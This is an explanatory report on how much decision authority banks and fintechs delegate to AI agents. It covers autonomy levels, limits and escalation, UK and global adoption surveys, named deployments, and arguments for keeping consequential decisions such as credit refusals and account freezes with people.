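# How much decision authority banks and fintechs should give autonomous AI agents

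## What it means to give an AI agent authority in a bank

Banks, lenders and payment companies have used software for decades to score loan applicants, flag suspicious payments and answer routine questions. They are now adding AI agents, which are systems built on a language model that plan steps towards a goal and carry them out through tools such as databases and payment systems. With the right tools, an agent can refund a customer, clear an alert about possible money laundering, move money between accounts or refuse a loan. A bank or fintech (a younger, technology-led financial firm) must decide which of these actions the agent may take alone, which need a person's approval first, and when the agent must stop and pass the case to someone else.

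When a bank gives an AI agent authority, it grants a decision right, which is the authority to settle a given kind of case, up to a stated limit, without asking anyone else. A branch manager who may waive fees of up to £100 has a decision right. She has it whether or not her judgement is good, and the bank can withdraw it without changing anything about her. An AI agent's authority is likewise separate from its abilities, though discussions of AI tend to confuse the two.

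### What makes a system an agent

Suppose a customer uses her banking app to dispute a £400 card payment to an online electronics shop. She does not recognise the payment and wants the money back.

A fixed rule could deal with some disputes of this kind, for example by refunding every disputed payment under £20 to a customer with no other claim that year. Staff write each condition, and the same facts always give the same result. A scoring model would use the amount, the time, the shop and the device used to order to estimate the chance of fraud, say 70%. Nothing happens to the £400 until a person or a rule acts on that estimate. A chatbot would answer in words, perhaps explaining how to make a claim.

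An agent starts from a goal, such as settling a dispute under the bank's policy, and works out the steps as it goes. It might look up the card record, find that the parcel went to the customer's own address, and ask her whether anyone else at home uses the card, even though no script contained that question. It can then issue the refund or send the refusal. *Governing Agentic AI in FinTech* (Han, 2026) lists four features that separate an agent from a plain language model: it breaks a goal into tasks, calls on outside tools and data, keeps track of its progress between steps, and revises its plan. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates national financial authorities, has drafted a set of voluntary practices, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (June 2026 draft). Its glossary also mentions limited human oversight as a common trait of agents.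 It is better to leave oversight out of the definition, because the bank has to choose how much there is.

Older software could already make some decisions, such as refusing a loan when a score fell below a cut-off, without human review. AI agents differ because nobody has written down their steps in advance. In one of the Board's worked examples, a firm pairs an agent with a language model for some operational tasks. The model introduces an element of chance, so the agent could repeat a task, do things in the wrong order or act outside its range. In the card dispute, repeating a task could mean paying out £800.

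### How banks delegate to their staff

Banks have long let people commit the bank's money within limits. The Basel Committee's *General credit risk management* (2026), guidance from the international committee of bank supervisors, describes the chain of authority for lending. The board approves the credit strategy and main policies, and reviews them at least once a year. Senior managers write the procedures and make sure each approval and review duty clearly belongs to someone. The policies cover the structure of limits, who may approve what, and how the bank handles and reports exceptions.

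In a typical bank, lending limits rise with seniority. As an illustration, a junior lender might approve loans up to £25,000, her manager up to £250,000, and a committee anything larger. Two-person approval means that one employee sets up a payment and another releases it. Separation of duties means that different people bring in, analyse and approve a loan, so that whoever gets credit for the sale does not also judge the risk. A loan that falls outside policy goes to someone with more authority. These controls rest on assumptions about people. The Basel Committee expects staff to understand the bank's policy, be fully capable of the work and answer for following the rules, and it warns boards against pay schemes that reward exceeding limits.

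Limits work well for software, and in one respect better than for people, because a bank can put a runtime check between the agent and the payment system. The check automatically tests each proposed action against the agent's permissions and limits, and blocks any payment over the limit. Much of what the Financial Stability Board lists for agents would be familiar to a branch manager: an individual identifier for each agent, a list of prohibited actions, the minimum access the task requires, and human approval or dual authorisation above a set value.

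An AI agent needs a cap on its running total as well as on each case, because it can settle far more cases than a person. A clerk who settles 40 disputes a day with a £500 limit on each can pay out at most £20,000 a day. An agent that settles 4,000 a day under the same limit could pay out £2 million before anyone checks the total.

Two-person approval carries over to AI agents only if the second check is independent of the first. If two employees each miss one bad payment in ten, and their mistakes are unrelated, one bad payment in a hundred gets past both. Two copies of the same model with the same instructions tend to miss the same payments, so the share that gets past both may stay close to one in ten. Separation of duties has the same weakness when one model runs both the agent that prepares a loan and the agent that approves it.

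Personal accountability does not carry over to an agent. It has no pay or career to lose, so a member of staff has to answer for it, and the Board's draft leaves ultimate accountability with firms and individuals even where machines do most of the monitoring. A bank also cannot assume, as it more or less can with a trained lender, that an agent will behave next month as it did when tested. In a credit experiment by Han, a routine model refresh moved one applicant's score by 0.0092, enough to cross the policy threshold. Han concludes that a firm should reauthorise an agent whenever there is a material change in the model, the arrangement of agents around it or the evidence the firm keeps.

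The Financial Stability Board's June draft suggested adapting human-resources controls to treat AI agents as "synthetic employees", but the final version of 15 October drops the idea. According to CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI*, a Reuters report, the Board now asks firms to recognise that agents "do not reason like humans" and may interpret goals in unexpected ways. PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026) also quotes the final text on how an agent's actions and capabilities can change when it gains new tools or receives new prompts. The change from the draft seems right, because limits and referral can still apply to software, but many other controls on staff assume a person.

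### Four levels of authority

Han sorts the authority of agents in finance into four levels. An agent that can only assist gathers information. One that can recommend proposes an answer, and a person decides. An agent that can act with approval prepares the action, waits for a person to agree and then carries it out. An agent that can act alone (Han's phrase is "act autonomously") carries out a decision that no person has seen. Han applies the levels to five areas of finance:

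| Area | Assist | Recommend | Act with approval | Act alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wealth management | Finds information | Recommends a mix of investments | Carries out an approved change to the mix | Changes the mix itself |
| Money-laundering checks | Retrieves evidence | Recommends what to do with an alert | Closes or escalates the alert | Monitors and acts |
| Lending | Retrieves credit data | Recommends terms | Issues approved terms | Approves, refuses or prices the loan |
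| Trading | Retrieves market data | Proposes trades | Submits approved orders | Executes trades and adapts |
| Settlement between agents | Matches records | Proposes terms | Submits the settlement | Negotiates and settles |

The model may be the same across an entire row. Han points out that when a credit agent only summarises an applicant's file, a person still makes the lending decision, but if the same agent can refuse the loan, the bank has to explain and defend a refusal that no employee made.

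*Artificial Intelligence in Finance and the Early-Career Skills Shift* (Sisodia, 2026) uses a similar scale but puts "executing within boundaries" where Han has action with approval. People set the boundaries beforehand but don't intervene in individual cases. On Han's scale, this would already count as acting alone, though within a limited scope.

Autonomy scales are older than language models. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces them to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for remotely operated undersea equipment. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), researchers now grade autonomy by the agent's performance, the agent's role or the user's role. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) grades it by the user's role. The user may be an operator who directs the work, a collaborator who shares it, a consultant whom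 the agent asks for advice, an approver who signs off consequential steps and clears blockages, or an observer who can only watch and press an emergency off-switch.

The levels described by Feng and colleagues match Han's only roughly. Han's assist level is close to their operator level. But an agent at their approver level acts alone most of the time and asks only at certain steps, so it falls across two of Han's levels. An agent at their observer level never hands a case over, which is more autonomy than a bank would usually want. Feng and colleagues also define the user as whoever makes the initial request. In the card dispute that is the customer, and no bank would let her approve her own refund. Han's levels fit banks better here because a bank needs to know who inside the firm holds the decision right. The argument by Feng and colleagues that autonomy is a design choice, separate from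 capability, still applies to banks. A developer can make a very capable agent ask before each step, or let a weak one run unattended on a simple task.

### The disputed payment at each level

If the agent may only assist, it gathers the card record, the shop's details and the customer's earlier disputes for the £400 claim. A case handler then reads the file, decides, and makes the refund herself. The customer waits in a queue, perhaps for a day or two.

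If the agent may recommend, the handler opens the same file and finds a proposal to refund the £400 because the order came from a device the customer has never used. The handler can agree, disagree or investigate further, and she still issues any refund herself. The customer probably gets an answer sooner but would otherwise notice no difference.

If the agent has authority to act with approval, it prepares the credit to the account, the message to the customer, and the chargeback, which is the bank's claim through the card network to recover the money from the shop's side. The handler sees a summary and two buttons. Once she approves, the agent carries out all three steps in seconds, so the customer mostly waits for the handler to reach the case.

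When the agent acts alone, the customer gets her £400 or her refusal while she still has the app open. A person reviews the case only if she appeals, the agent passes it on, or somebody later picks it for a sample check. This is the best service of the four for a customer whose valid claim the agent accepts. It may well be the worst for one whom the agent wrongly refuses, because nobody at the bank has looked at her case and she has to work out for herself how to reach a person. A bank could let the agent pay refunds alone but require a person to approve every refusal.

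### Oversight, exceptions and escalation

The industry has its own terms for the person's role. "Human in the loop" means that a person approves each decision before it takes effect, as the handler does with her two buttons. The Financial Stability Board suggests this where accuracy matters more than speed, such as when approving a health insurance claim. "Human on the loop" means that a person monitors the agent and steps in only when needed. The Board's example is a chatbot that handles routine enquiries and alerts staff when a customer seems frustrated. Either approach can be combined with other forms of oversight. People "in command" decide how much autonomy the agent has and set its guardrails. A kill switch halts the agent or gradually returns its work to staff, and a right of appeal lets the customer challenge the result.

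An exception is a case that falls outside the rules, limits or conditions under which the agent may act. Escalation means passing a case from the agent to a person with the authority to decide it. An exception does not always lead to an escalation. Suppose the bank lets the agent act alone on disputes up to £500 unless there are signs of a scam. A customer disputing a £400 payment mentions that a man who said he was from the bank's security team rang her that morning and asked for a code. Her case is now an exception, but a runtime check on the amount would still let the agent refuse her claim. The case reaches a person only if the agent treats her remark as a reason to stop.

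Feng and colleagues leave open how an agent can reliably tell which actions are consequential enough to need approval. According to CNA, the Financial Stability Board's final guidance is that firms should set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must ask. Such triggers help less with situations the bank didn't anticipate, such as the phone call.

### When a recommendation is already a decision

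When an agent recommends an action or asks for approval, the handler formally makes the decision. Whether she does so in practice depends on whether she would reject a bad proposal. Suppose the agent proposes to refuse 50 disputes in a week and the handler confirms all 50. The customers would have received the same letters if a script had approved every proposal, so the agent has determined the outcomes and the handler has added only a delay and a name on the file.

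A handler who agrees with all 50 of the agent's proposals may still be checking them, because the agent may have been right every time. A bank can find out by slipping in cases with known errors, or by having a second handler decide a sample without seeing the proposals. A heavy workload can also suggest that a handler isn't checking. With 200 approvals to get through in a seven-and-a-half-hour day, she has two and a quarter minutes for each, which leaves little time to open the card record and read the shop's reply.

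The Financial Stability Board counts oversight as meaningful only if people have the ability, authority and incentive to intervene, and it advises firms to investigate where staff consistently approve an agent's recommendations unchanged. Feng and colleagues also worry about "meaningless rubber stamping" by approvers who have stopped paying attention. People can come to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny, which researchers call automation bias. Data-protection law has its own test of when a recommendation counts as a decision. A bank therefore cannot determine an agent's level from the design of the screen, because an agent it has classified as "recommend" may already hold the decision right.

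### Three positions

There are three broad positions on how much authority a bank should give AI agents. The most cautious is that people should make every consequential decision, such as refusing a loan or a refund, while agents prepare the work. A middle position is to set an agent's authority separately for each type of action, based on how serious a mistake would be and how easily the bank could undo it. The most permissive is that agents should make a wide range of decisions, with automated checks on what they do and people handling the exceptions.

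## How much authority banks and fintechs have handed over

Most financial firms that use AI agents are still close to the most cautious of the three positions. In a 2026 survey by British regulators, four in five of the firms that answered detailed questions had deployed agents, but fewer than one in ten expected to let an agent start a payment, execute a trade or approve an outcome for a customer within the next year. Other surveys report very different figures, mostly because they count different things.

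### What British firms told their regulators

*Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, received responses from 118 firms, 50 of them UK banks. The firms reported that 55% of their AI use cases (single applications, such as a model that flags suspicious card payments) involved some automated decision-making, but only 2% made decisions with full autonomy. Agents run on general-purpose models called foundation models, which accounted for only 17% of use cases, so few of the use cases can have been agents and the 2% figure mostly describes older software.

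The regulators published their next edition on 26 October 2026. According to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), 196 firms responded, and 105 of them completed the full survey, which included the questions on agents. Of those, 80% had deployed agents and another 14% planned to within a year. They also reported how much their agents could do:

- 80% used agents for decision support.
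- 46% had agents that carry out actions within predefined rules.
- 22% had agents with conditional autonomy, which need a person's approval for certain actions.
- 2% had agents with broad autonomy, which start and carry out actions with little human involvement at the time.

The percentages add up to more than 100 because one firm can have several kinds of agent.

The 2% in this survey is not directly comparable to the 2% from 2024, because the regulators counted use cases then and firms now. If one of a bank's 50 AI applications ran entirely on its own, the regulators would have counted 2% of the bank's use cases as autonomous in 2024, but in 2026 they would count the whole bank as a firm with autonomous AI. If the 2026 percentages refer to all 105 firms, 2% is about two firms.

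The 46% figure is more informative about delegation. On Han's scale, carrying out actions within rules already counts as acting alone, so nearly half of these firms may have given an agent some small decision right. That right could be as minor as updating a customer's address, which is an action within rules just as refunding a customer is.

The most common agents were for office productivity and coding. Only 16% of firms used agents to send automated messages to customers, or 34% including those that planned to. For executing trades, initiating payments or approving customer outcomes, at most 9% used agents or planned to. In the case of the disputed £400 card payment, it would be ordinary for an agent to gather the card record for a handler but rare for one to decide whether the customer gets her money back.

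The survey was voluntary, as the law firm Burges Salmon noted when it opened, so firms with little to report could ignore it. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) cautions that the respondents and the scope of the questions had changed since 2024, and that the results describe the participating firms rather than the whole sector. The firms also differ widely in size. Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026) reports that the top ten respondents accounted for 43% of the AI systems reported and 62% of those that firms considered highly material. The two or so firms with broadly autonomous agents could be small brokers or some of the country's largest banks, whose agents would affect far more customers.

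### Why other surveys give other figures

The most widely repeated global figure is that 52% of financial firms have adopted agentic AI. It comes from the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), which is based on responses from 203 fintechs and 149 traditional institutions. Digital Today dates the fieldwork to between October 2025 and January 2026. The 52% includes 29% that were still piloting agentic AI and 23% that had reached what the researchers call "scaling" or "transforming".

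Fintechs were ahead of traditional institutions, by 57% to 45%. There were also more fintechs in the sample, but giving the two groups equal weight would only lower the total from 52% to 51%.

The Cambridge researchers describe the 52% as "active adoption". Retail Banker International reported the same result as firms "already experimenting" with agentic AI, which is accurate for the pilots but understates adoption among the other 23%.

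The Cloud Security Alliance, a security non-profit, reports a much higher figure for autonomy. According to CIO Dive, it found in June 2026 that 62% of financial services firms had deployed agents and that 93% of those gave the agents autonomy. That is about 58% of all the firms, compared with 2% in the British survey. The gap is hard to interpret without a definition of autonomy, which could include any action taken without prior approval, such as filing a document. The British regulators' "broad autonomy" is a far more demanding category, so their 46% for action within rules is probably a fairer comparison.

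At the low end, a March 2026 survey of 150 innovation leaders at UK banks found that only 31% were actively deploying AI of any type in core operations or decision-making. SaaScada, which sells core banking software, ran the survey, and The Paypers reported it in *SaaScada finds UK banks unprepared for agentic AI*. A bank could have told regulators it had agents and still fall outside that 31% if its programmers use a coding agent but it keeps AI away from its accounts and payments.

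| Survey | Who answered | What it measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank of England and FCA, 2024 | 118 UK firms | AI use cases with fully autonomous decisions | 2% of use cases |
| Bank of England and FCA, 2026, in DIGIT | 105 UK firms with full responses | Firms with any agent deployed | 80% |
| The same survey | The same firms | Firms with broadly autonomous agents | 2% |
| Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance | 203 fintechs and 149 traditional institutions worldwide | Firms piloting or using agentic AI | 52%, including 29% in pilots |
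| Cloud Security Alliance, in CIO Dive | Financial services firms | Firms with agents deployed | 62%, of which 93% give them autonomy |
| SaaScada, in The Paypers | 150 innovation leaders at UK banks | Any AI in core operations or decisions | 31% |

None of these results gives the share of decisions that agents make, which a bank would need in order to compare itself with its peers. A firm with one agent that answers staff questions about holiday leave counts as much as a firm whose agent settles thousands of card disputes.

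### What the agents do in practice

Individual deployments give a better idea of what firms have delegated, although the firms choose which ones to describe. The best-known examples at large American banks are assistants for staff. JPMorganChase's LLM Suite, an internal tool for drafting and developing ideas, reached 200,000 users within eight months of its release in 2024. Morgan Stanley's Debrief takes notes on client meetings, lists actions, saves a record in the client database and drafts a follow-up email that the adviser can edit. Goldman Sachs rolled out a general assistant across the firm in 2025. Sisodia, who collects these examples, takes the banks' statements as evidence of what they deployed, but not as independent evidence that productivity rose.

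Bank of America reports that more than 90% of its employees use its internal assistant and that Erica, the version for customers, had passed three billion interactions by 2025. These figures measure how much people use the assistants. A customer's request for her balance counts as an interaction even though it gives Erica no authority to make decisions.

JPMorgan also plans to add agents that can work through several steps. These agents might run for hours, but their authority depends on which of the bank's records and payments they can change. An agent that spends five hours reading company accounts and then gives a banker a memo is still at the assist level. An agent that can refund £400 through the payment system has more authority, even if the refund takes only a few seconds.

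The Financial Stability Board describes a more ambitious example, in which an agent at a large, unnamed international bank continuously looks for new patterns of fraud and proposes rules to catch them. The bank's fraud team must approve every new rule before it takes effect. The agent has contributed to three quarters of the bank's card fraud rules, and the Board credits it with helping to cut fraud losses over half a year by more than 20% from the same period a year earlier. This comparison cannot separate the agent's contribution from the effects of other measures or changes in what criminals attempted.

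This bank keeps a human in the loop, but its staff approve rules rather than individual payments. Once a rule is live, it can affect every customer whose payment matches its pattern. If a rule wrongly catches one payment in a thousand and the bank processes two million payments a day, a single careless approval would disrupt 2,000 legitimate payments daily. How much authority the bank has handed over therefore depends on what the approved rules do, not on how many approvals staff give.

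In lending, agents and similar tools mostly prepare loan files. The Board's examples include a medium-sized regional bank that uses generative AI to extract financial data and draft credit proposals for small businesses. This cut the time needed for a preliminary proposal from more than a day to 15 minutes. The extraction was over 80% accurate, so as many as a fifth of the figures could have been wrong. That level of accuracy may be acceptable for a draft that a credit approver checks, but it would be a poor basis for refusing a loan automatically.

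The Board reports that several banks use older kinds of AI models to approve or decline applications, particularly for credit cards and car loans. So a bank that would never let an agent refuse a loan may already let an older model do it.

Money laundering investigators also use generative AI mostly for support. Some medium and large institutions use it to combine information from several sources and write an account of a suspicious transaction. This saves time on each alert, but a person still has to decide whether to close or escalate it.

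### Customer service and two changes of course

Firms have come closest to letting agents settle cases alone in customer service. Klarna, a Swedish fintech that lets shoppers pay in instalments, announced in February 2024 that its AI assistant had handled two thirds of its customer service chats in the first month. Its tasks included refunds and returns. Klarna said the assistant did the work of 700 full-time staff and that customers resolved their problems in under two minutes instead of 11. The announcement gave no monetary limit and didn't make clear whether the assistant decided on refunds or started a process that other software completed. In the case of the disputed £400, deciding on the refund would be a decision right, while starting the process would be closer to filling in a form.

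In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had put too much weight on cost and that quality had suffered. Klarna began recruiting people again so that customers could always speak to a person. It kept its AI assistant, however, and that November put the assistant's output at the equivalent of 853 full-time staff. Klarna therefore mainly changed escalation, making it easier for customers to reach a person while the assistant still handled most of the work.

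Commonwealth Bank of Australia kept its voice bot but reversed a plan to cut staff. In July 2025 it announced that it would cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing the bot, which it said had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The Finance Sector Union replied that call volumes were rising and that managers were offering overtime. In August the bank apologised and said the roles were not redundant. A bot can reduce the calls that reach staff in a given week without resolving the customers' problems, and some of those customers will ring back.

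Neither company said that an agent had made bad financial decisions. A firm that withdrew an agent's authority to make a decision would have little reason to announce it, so the publicly known reversals are probably only some of those that have happened.

The deployments fall roughly into these levels of authority. The fraud agent could arguably belong under "act with approval", depending on whether the agent or a staff member puts an approved rule into effect.

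| Level | Firm and task | Stated limit | Human role | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assist | JPMorganChase, office work | Drafting and developing ideas | Staff decide what to use | 200,000 users within eight months |
| Assist | Morgan Stanley, client meetings | Notes, actions, records and draft emails | Adviser can edit the email | Several administrative tasks combined |
| Assist | Bank of America, staff support | Internal questions | Staff act on the answers | Over 90% of employees use it |
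| Recommend | Unnamed regional bank, small-business credit | Data extraction and draft proposals | Credit approver reviews | More than a day cut to 15 minutes |
| Recommend | Unnamed international bank, card fraud | Proposing detection rules | Fraud team approves every rule | Fraud losses down over 20% |
| Act alone on routine cases | Klarna, customer service | No monetary limit announced | Customer can ask for a person | Two thirds of chats in the first month |
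| Act alone on routine cases | Commonwealth Bank of Australia, telephone enquiries | Incoming calls | Staff take other calls | Claimed 2,000 fewer calls a week; job cuts reversed |

### How far to trust the claims

Every result in the second table comes from the firm concerned, and the surveys also rely on firms' own answers. In *An agentic bank?*, in the trade magazine Risk.net, Alexander and Xiao (2026) advise taking claims of AI adoption "with a pinch of salt" because there is no clear definition or way to gauge the return on investment. The Cambridge results support the point about returns. Among industry respondents, 55% found it difficult to measure the value of AI, rising to 76% among large financial institutions. While 40% reported higher profits from AI, 43% reported no change.

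Another Cambridge result gives some reason to doubt the adoption figures. Of the industry respondents, 53% spent under $100,000 a year on AI, yet reported high maturity in generative and agentic AI. The researchers suggest that ready-made products from AI providers are easier to adopt than older techniques, which is plausible for a small fintech that buys a subscription. But $100,000 would not pay for many specialists to connect an agent to a bank's payment system, test it and monitor it, so at least some of these firms must be describing fairly modest uses of AI as mature.

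Banks also have a commercial reason to sound advanced. Norman's *AI in banks?* quotes two unnamed industry figures at a conference held by the banking software company Temenos. One called AI "a game of marketing", and the other complained that "anyone can say they're doing AI and their stock pops". Anonymous conference remarks are weak evidence, but the FCA found something similar when it looked at firms' practices during 2026. The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026) lists the FCA's examples of poor practice, which include overstating what AI tools can do and launching automated customer journeys without enough testing.

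SaaScada's survey attributes slow adoption to old systems and poor data, but SaaScada sells replacements for old systems and so has an interest in that conclusion. *Agents of Change* (2026), from techUK, the trade body for British technology companies, documents live deployments in fraud, customer operations, capital markets, insurance and payments. Its cases can establish that such systems exist, but they are less useful for judging how common the systems are, since a trade body has good reason to collect successes.

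Firms could also understate how much they have delegated. A firm answering its regulator has less reason to boast than one addressing investors, and may choose the more cautious answer. More importantly, an agent would still count as decision support even if staff approved its proposals without scrutiny. Firms could therefore have delegated more than the British figures suggest, though useful adoption is less widespread than the announcements imply.

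### Decisions that few firms have delegated

The sources agree most on what agents are not doing. The Financial Stability Board says banks are more cautious about using AI for core financial decisions that affect customers, because of the risks and because the results are hard to explain. It also found little evidence of generative AI trading with full autonomy, although firms are exploring agents that scan the news, generate signals and prepare orders. Both findings fit the 9% ceiling in the British survey.

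Payments may be the next area to change. According to Legal 500, applications to the FCA's AI Lab and its testing environment rose by roughly 50% in a year and included several pilots in which agents make payments. A pilot can cap the number of customers and the sums involved, so these applications are evidence of what firms hope to do rather than of what authority they have granted.

Bankers and their suppliers tend to draw the line at letting an agent make judgements about customers. Mathur, in *AI agents could transform banking, but risks remain, say industry experts*, reports on an industry conference in Mumbai in October 2026, where Paritosh Wechalekar of the consultancy Accenture contrasted an agent that collects and verifies documents with one that approves a loan by itself. He made the same distinction between identifying a payment that might be fraudulent and declaring that it is,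 since a legitimate payment can also look unusual. An agent limited in this way could question the claim of the customer with the £400 dispute but could not reject it.

Many firms may not yet be equipped to give AI agents more authority. In the British survey, 94% of those that gave full responses had firm-wide policies, principles or standards for AI, but only around half reported ongoing monitoring of their systems, and a similar share reported periodic reviews. A bank without ongoing monitoring would struggle to tell whether an agent that settles disputes alone had started refusing valid claims.

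## The case for keeping consequential decisions with people

People who take the most cautious position want a person to decide a case only if the outcome could seriously harm a customer. The agent can read the documents, check the records, draft the letter and carry out the person's decision without approval for each step. With the disputed £400 payment, it could pay a claim that looks valid, but only a case handler could refuse one.

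Keeping consequential decisions with people takes far fewer staff than it sounds, because only some decisions are reserved. Suppose the agent handles 4,000 disputes a day and proposes to refuse 300 of them. At ten minutes a file, checking the 300 takes about seven handlers, while checking all 4,000 would take about 90.

### Who argues for it

Supporters tend to argue for parts of the position rather than the whole. In Britain, the Treasury Committee's *Artificial intelligence in financial services* (2026), a report by MPs, warned of the risks of poor AI supervision and criticised the authorities for a "wait and see" approach. The Treasury, the Bank of England and the FCA all rejected that description, according to Financial Institutions News' *Regulators reject AI "wait and see" criticism* (2026). They replied that existing rules apply to AI and that they would intervene in proportion to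 the risk. The dispute is about how closely regulators supervise firms, and closer supervision need not change who makes a bank's lending decisions. The academics who gave evidence to the Committee came closer to addressing who should decide.

The foreword to *The Mills Review*, the FCA's study of AI in retail finance, describes full autonomy as "unlikely to sit well" with current regulation or with what British society wants. The Financial Ombudsman Service, which rules on customers' complaints against financial firms, already uses AI to help staff identify the central issues in a case faster, "whilst decisions remain human".

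Consumer groups worry mostly about what happens after a mistake. Which? (2026) told the FCA that many customers may be uncomfortable challenging an agent's decision. Citizens Advice raised concerns about unclear liability for agents' decisions and poorer customer support in its submission, *Review into the long-term impact of AI on retail financial services*. In the United States, Consumer Reports complains in *The Consumer Finance AI Standard* that AI already decides who gets a loan "with almost no accountability when it gets it wrong". Unions also have an interest, but the dispute at Commonwealth Bank was about jobs rather than who should decide a customer's case.

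### Five kinds of decision to reserve

These concerns point to five kinds of decision that a person would make:

- Refusing credit. A refusal can cost someone a home, or the car she needs for work, and a model that has learned from past lending may repeat its unfairness. Approvals could still go through automatically if the bank has checked that the customer can afford the loan.
- Freezing or closing an account. The customer can lose access to wages, rent money and food money all at once.
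- Reporting a customer as suspicious. A bank that suspects money laundering reports it to the authorities, and in Britain staff who tell the customer about the report may commit an offence. He can't correct a mistake he doesn't know about, so somebody inside the bank has to look for the innocent explanation.
- Sending large or unusual payments. Money can be out of reach within minutes of leaving the bank, and an unusual payment is by definition one with few similar cases to learn from.
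- Deciding cases that involve vulnerable customers, such as people who are ill, recently bereaved or dependent on a relative to manage their money. They often find it hardest to notice an error and pursue it. Senyo (2025), in *A Response to AI in Financial Services Inquiry*, recommended that firms should have to offer these customers human support alongside automated services.

Sisodia draws a similar boundary based on how serious a decision is, how easily it can be undone and how well someone can independently check the answer. AI would only find and organise information when a decision is serious, hard to undo and hard to check. If good independent checks exist, AI could also recommend or prepare the action, but a person would still have to approve it.

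Account closures illustrate why a person should assess suspicions of crime. New British rules for contracts agreed from 28 April 2026 give customers 90 days' notice and a clear written explanation. But as Which?'s *New rules to stop banks from unfairly closing your account* explains, a bank doesn't have to give minimum notice if it thinks criminals are using the account. An innocent customer whom the bank suspects can therefore get the least warning.

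The list has two problems. First, several banks already let older models refuse credit, so a strict version of this position would take back decisions that software has made for years. Its supporters could settle for having a person review only the refusals that customers contest, but that wouldn't help customers who are too uncomfortable or too busy to complain. Second, a bank often doesn't know that a customer is vulnerable. If the agent doesn't detect this, the case never reaches the person who is supposed to decide it.

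### Facts that are not in the file

An agent bases its decisions on the records it can access and the answers to the questions it asks. These may not include the fact that explains a strange transaction, such as a death in the family, a new job or a separation.

The Payments Association's *How AI-powered banking tools are failing vulnerable customers* quotes a survey respondent who said that AI had blocked an application because of a registered power of attorney, which lets one person legally manage another's affairs. An automated fraud check may flag instructions from a third party as attempted theft, while a staff member who phones may find that a daughter is looking after her father. In the same survey, 14% of vulnerable customers who had failed to complete a task reported a financial impact, such as a missed payment, compared with 1.5% of other customers. The survey covers many kinds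 of digital tasks, so it is better evidence of who suffers when automation fails than of how often an agent makes a wrong decision.

Sandra Wachter, a professor of technology and regulation at Oxford, told the Treasury Committee that AI cannot say "Stop" and ask whether a bank realises that it lends to women and men at different rates (*Oral evidence*, 2025). This overstates the limits of today's agents, because a bank can instruct one to compare the rates and alert staff if they differ. But a bank will find it much harder to instruct an agent to check for something that nobody there has thought of.

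A human decision-maker only helps with this if she can find things out for herself. A handler who reads only the agent's summary knows less than the agent does. She also needs the time and permission to phone the customer, and the authority to accept his account.

### Reasons from someone who can change the outcome

A bank that refuses a customer owes her reasons, and supporters of keeping these decisions with people think the reasons should come from someone who can still change the decision. *Will AI really make banking better for customers?* (2026), an academic commentary in The Conversation, judges AI in banking by whether customers can understand decisions, challenge mistakes and reach a human when things go wrong.

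Software can already explain some decisions to customers. Wachter described counterfactual explanations, which tell the customer what would have led to a different result. In her example, a bank tells an applicant that it refused her loan because she earns £40,000, and that it would have approved the loan if she earned £50,000. That explanation is clear, specific and probably more useful than what many applicants hear from a call centre.

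But suppose the applicant earned £40,000 only because she was on maternity leave for part of the year. The agent's explanation would be accurate, but its decision would still be wrong. An agent could accept a new payslip if the bank's rules allow it. If she thinks the rule itself shouldn't apply to her, she needs someone with the power to make an exception. A human call handler who can only read out the agent's reasons can't help her. The law gives customers some rights to human review, but the argument doesn't depend on them.

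Neil Lawrence, a professor of machine learning at Cambridge, told the Treasury Committee that people needed to be put back into automated systems to spot serious errors early. His example was Horizon, the Post Office accounting system whose faults led to wrongful prosecutions of the people who ran local branches. The example doesn't quite support leaving decisions with people, because the decisions to prosecute were made by people who trusted the computer. Lawrence also suggested that generative AI could help by letting ordinary staff question a system in plain English and find its faults sooner.

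### A frozen account on payday

If a bank wrongly refuses the £400 dispute, it can apologise and pay the money later with interest. The customer has had a bad month, but she gets back most of what she lost. Freezing someone's account can do damage that the bank cannot repay.

Amir, an invented customer, has just started a new job. At six on a Friday morning his new employer pays him £3,900, which includes two months of back pay. Ten minutes later he sends £1,300 to his sister, who pays the rent on their flat. A bank might also see a large sum arrive from an unfamiliar company and a transfer leave at once if criminals were using his account to pass on stolen money.

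| Time | The agent decides | A person decides |
|---|---|---|
| Friday, 06:10 | The agent freezes the whole account | The agent holds the £1,300 transfer and sends a file to the duty investigator |
| 07:30 | Amir can't buy a train ticket and misses his shift | He buys a ticket and goes to work |
| 09:10 | His phone and electricity payments fail | The investigator reads the file and rings him |
| 09:45 | A chatbot tells him that the account is under review | He has explained the back pay and sent his payslip, and the investigator releases the transfer |
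| 12:00 | His sister can't pay the landlord | His sister pays the landlord |
| 17:00 | The review team goes home with his case in the queue | The case is closed |
| Monday, 11:00 | A reviewer reads his payslip and unfreezes the account | |

The agent's decision keeps Amir from his money for nearly 77 hours, while the investigator's check delays one payment by just over three and a half hours. The bank can reimburse him for his late fees and perhaps his lost wages, but it can't undo the weekend he lost or the damage to his reputation with a new employer.

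This comparison overstates the benefit of having a person decide, though. Amir does better partly because the bank holds one payment instead of the whole account, and because an investigator is on duty at nine. If the investigator had a two-day queue, Amir's sister would still be waiting on Monday. An agent that could ask for the payslip and lift its own freeze might have released the money by half past six.

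The bank also couldn't have waited for the investigator before acting. If criminals had been using the account, the £1,300 would have gone at 06:10. A workable version of this position therefore has to let the agent impose a short hold, even though a hold that nobody reviews is itself a serious decision. The bank could hold only the suspicious payment and require a person to confirm or lift the hold within, say, four hours. It would then need staff at night and at weekends, when a cheaper version of this policy would probably fail.

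### Staff who stop deciding

People learn to judge credit files and fraud cases by judging a lot of them. If agents take over the decisions, the staff who are supposed to catch the agents' mistakes get less practice, and new staff may never get any. Sisodia points out that the workers who gain most from AI help are often those who would traditionally have learned by doing the tasks AI now performs.

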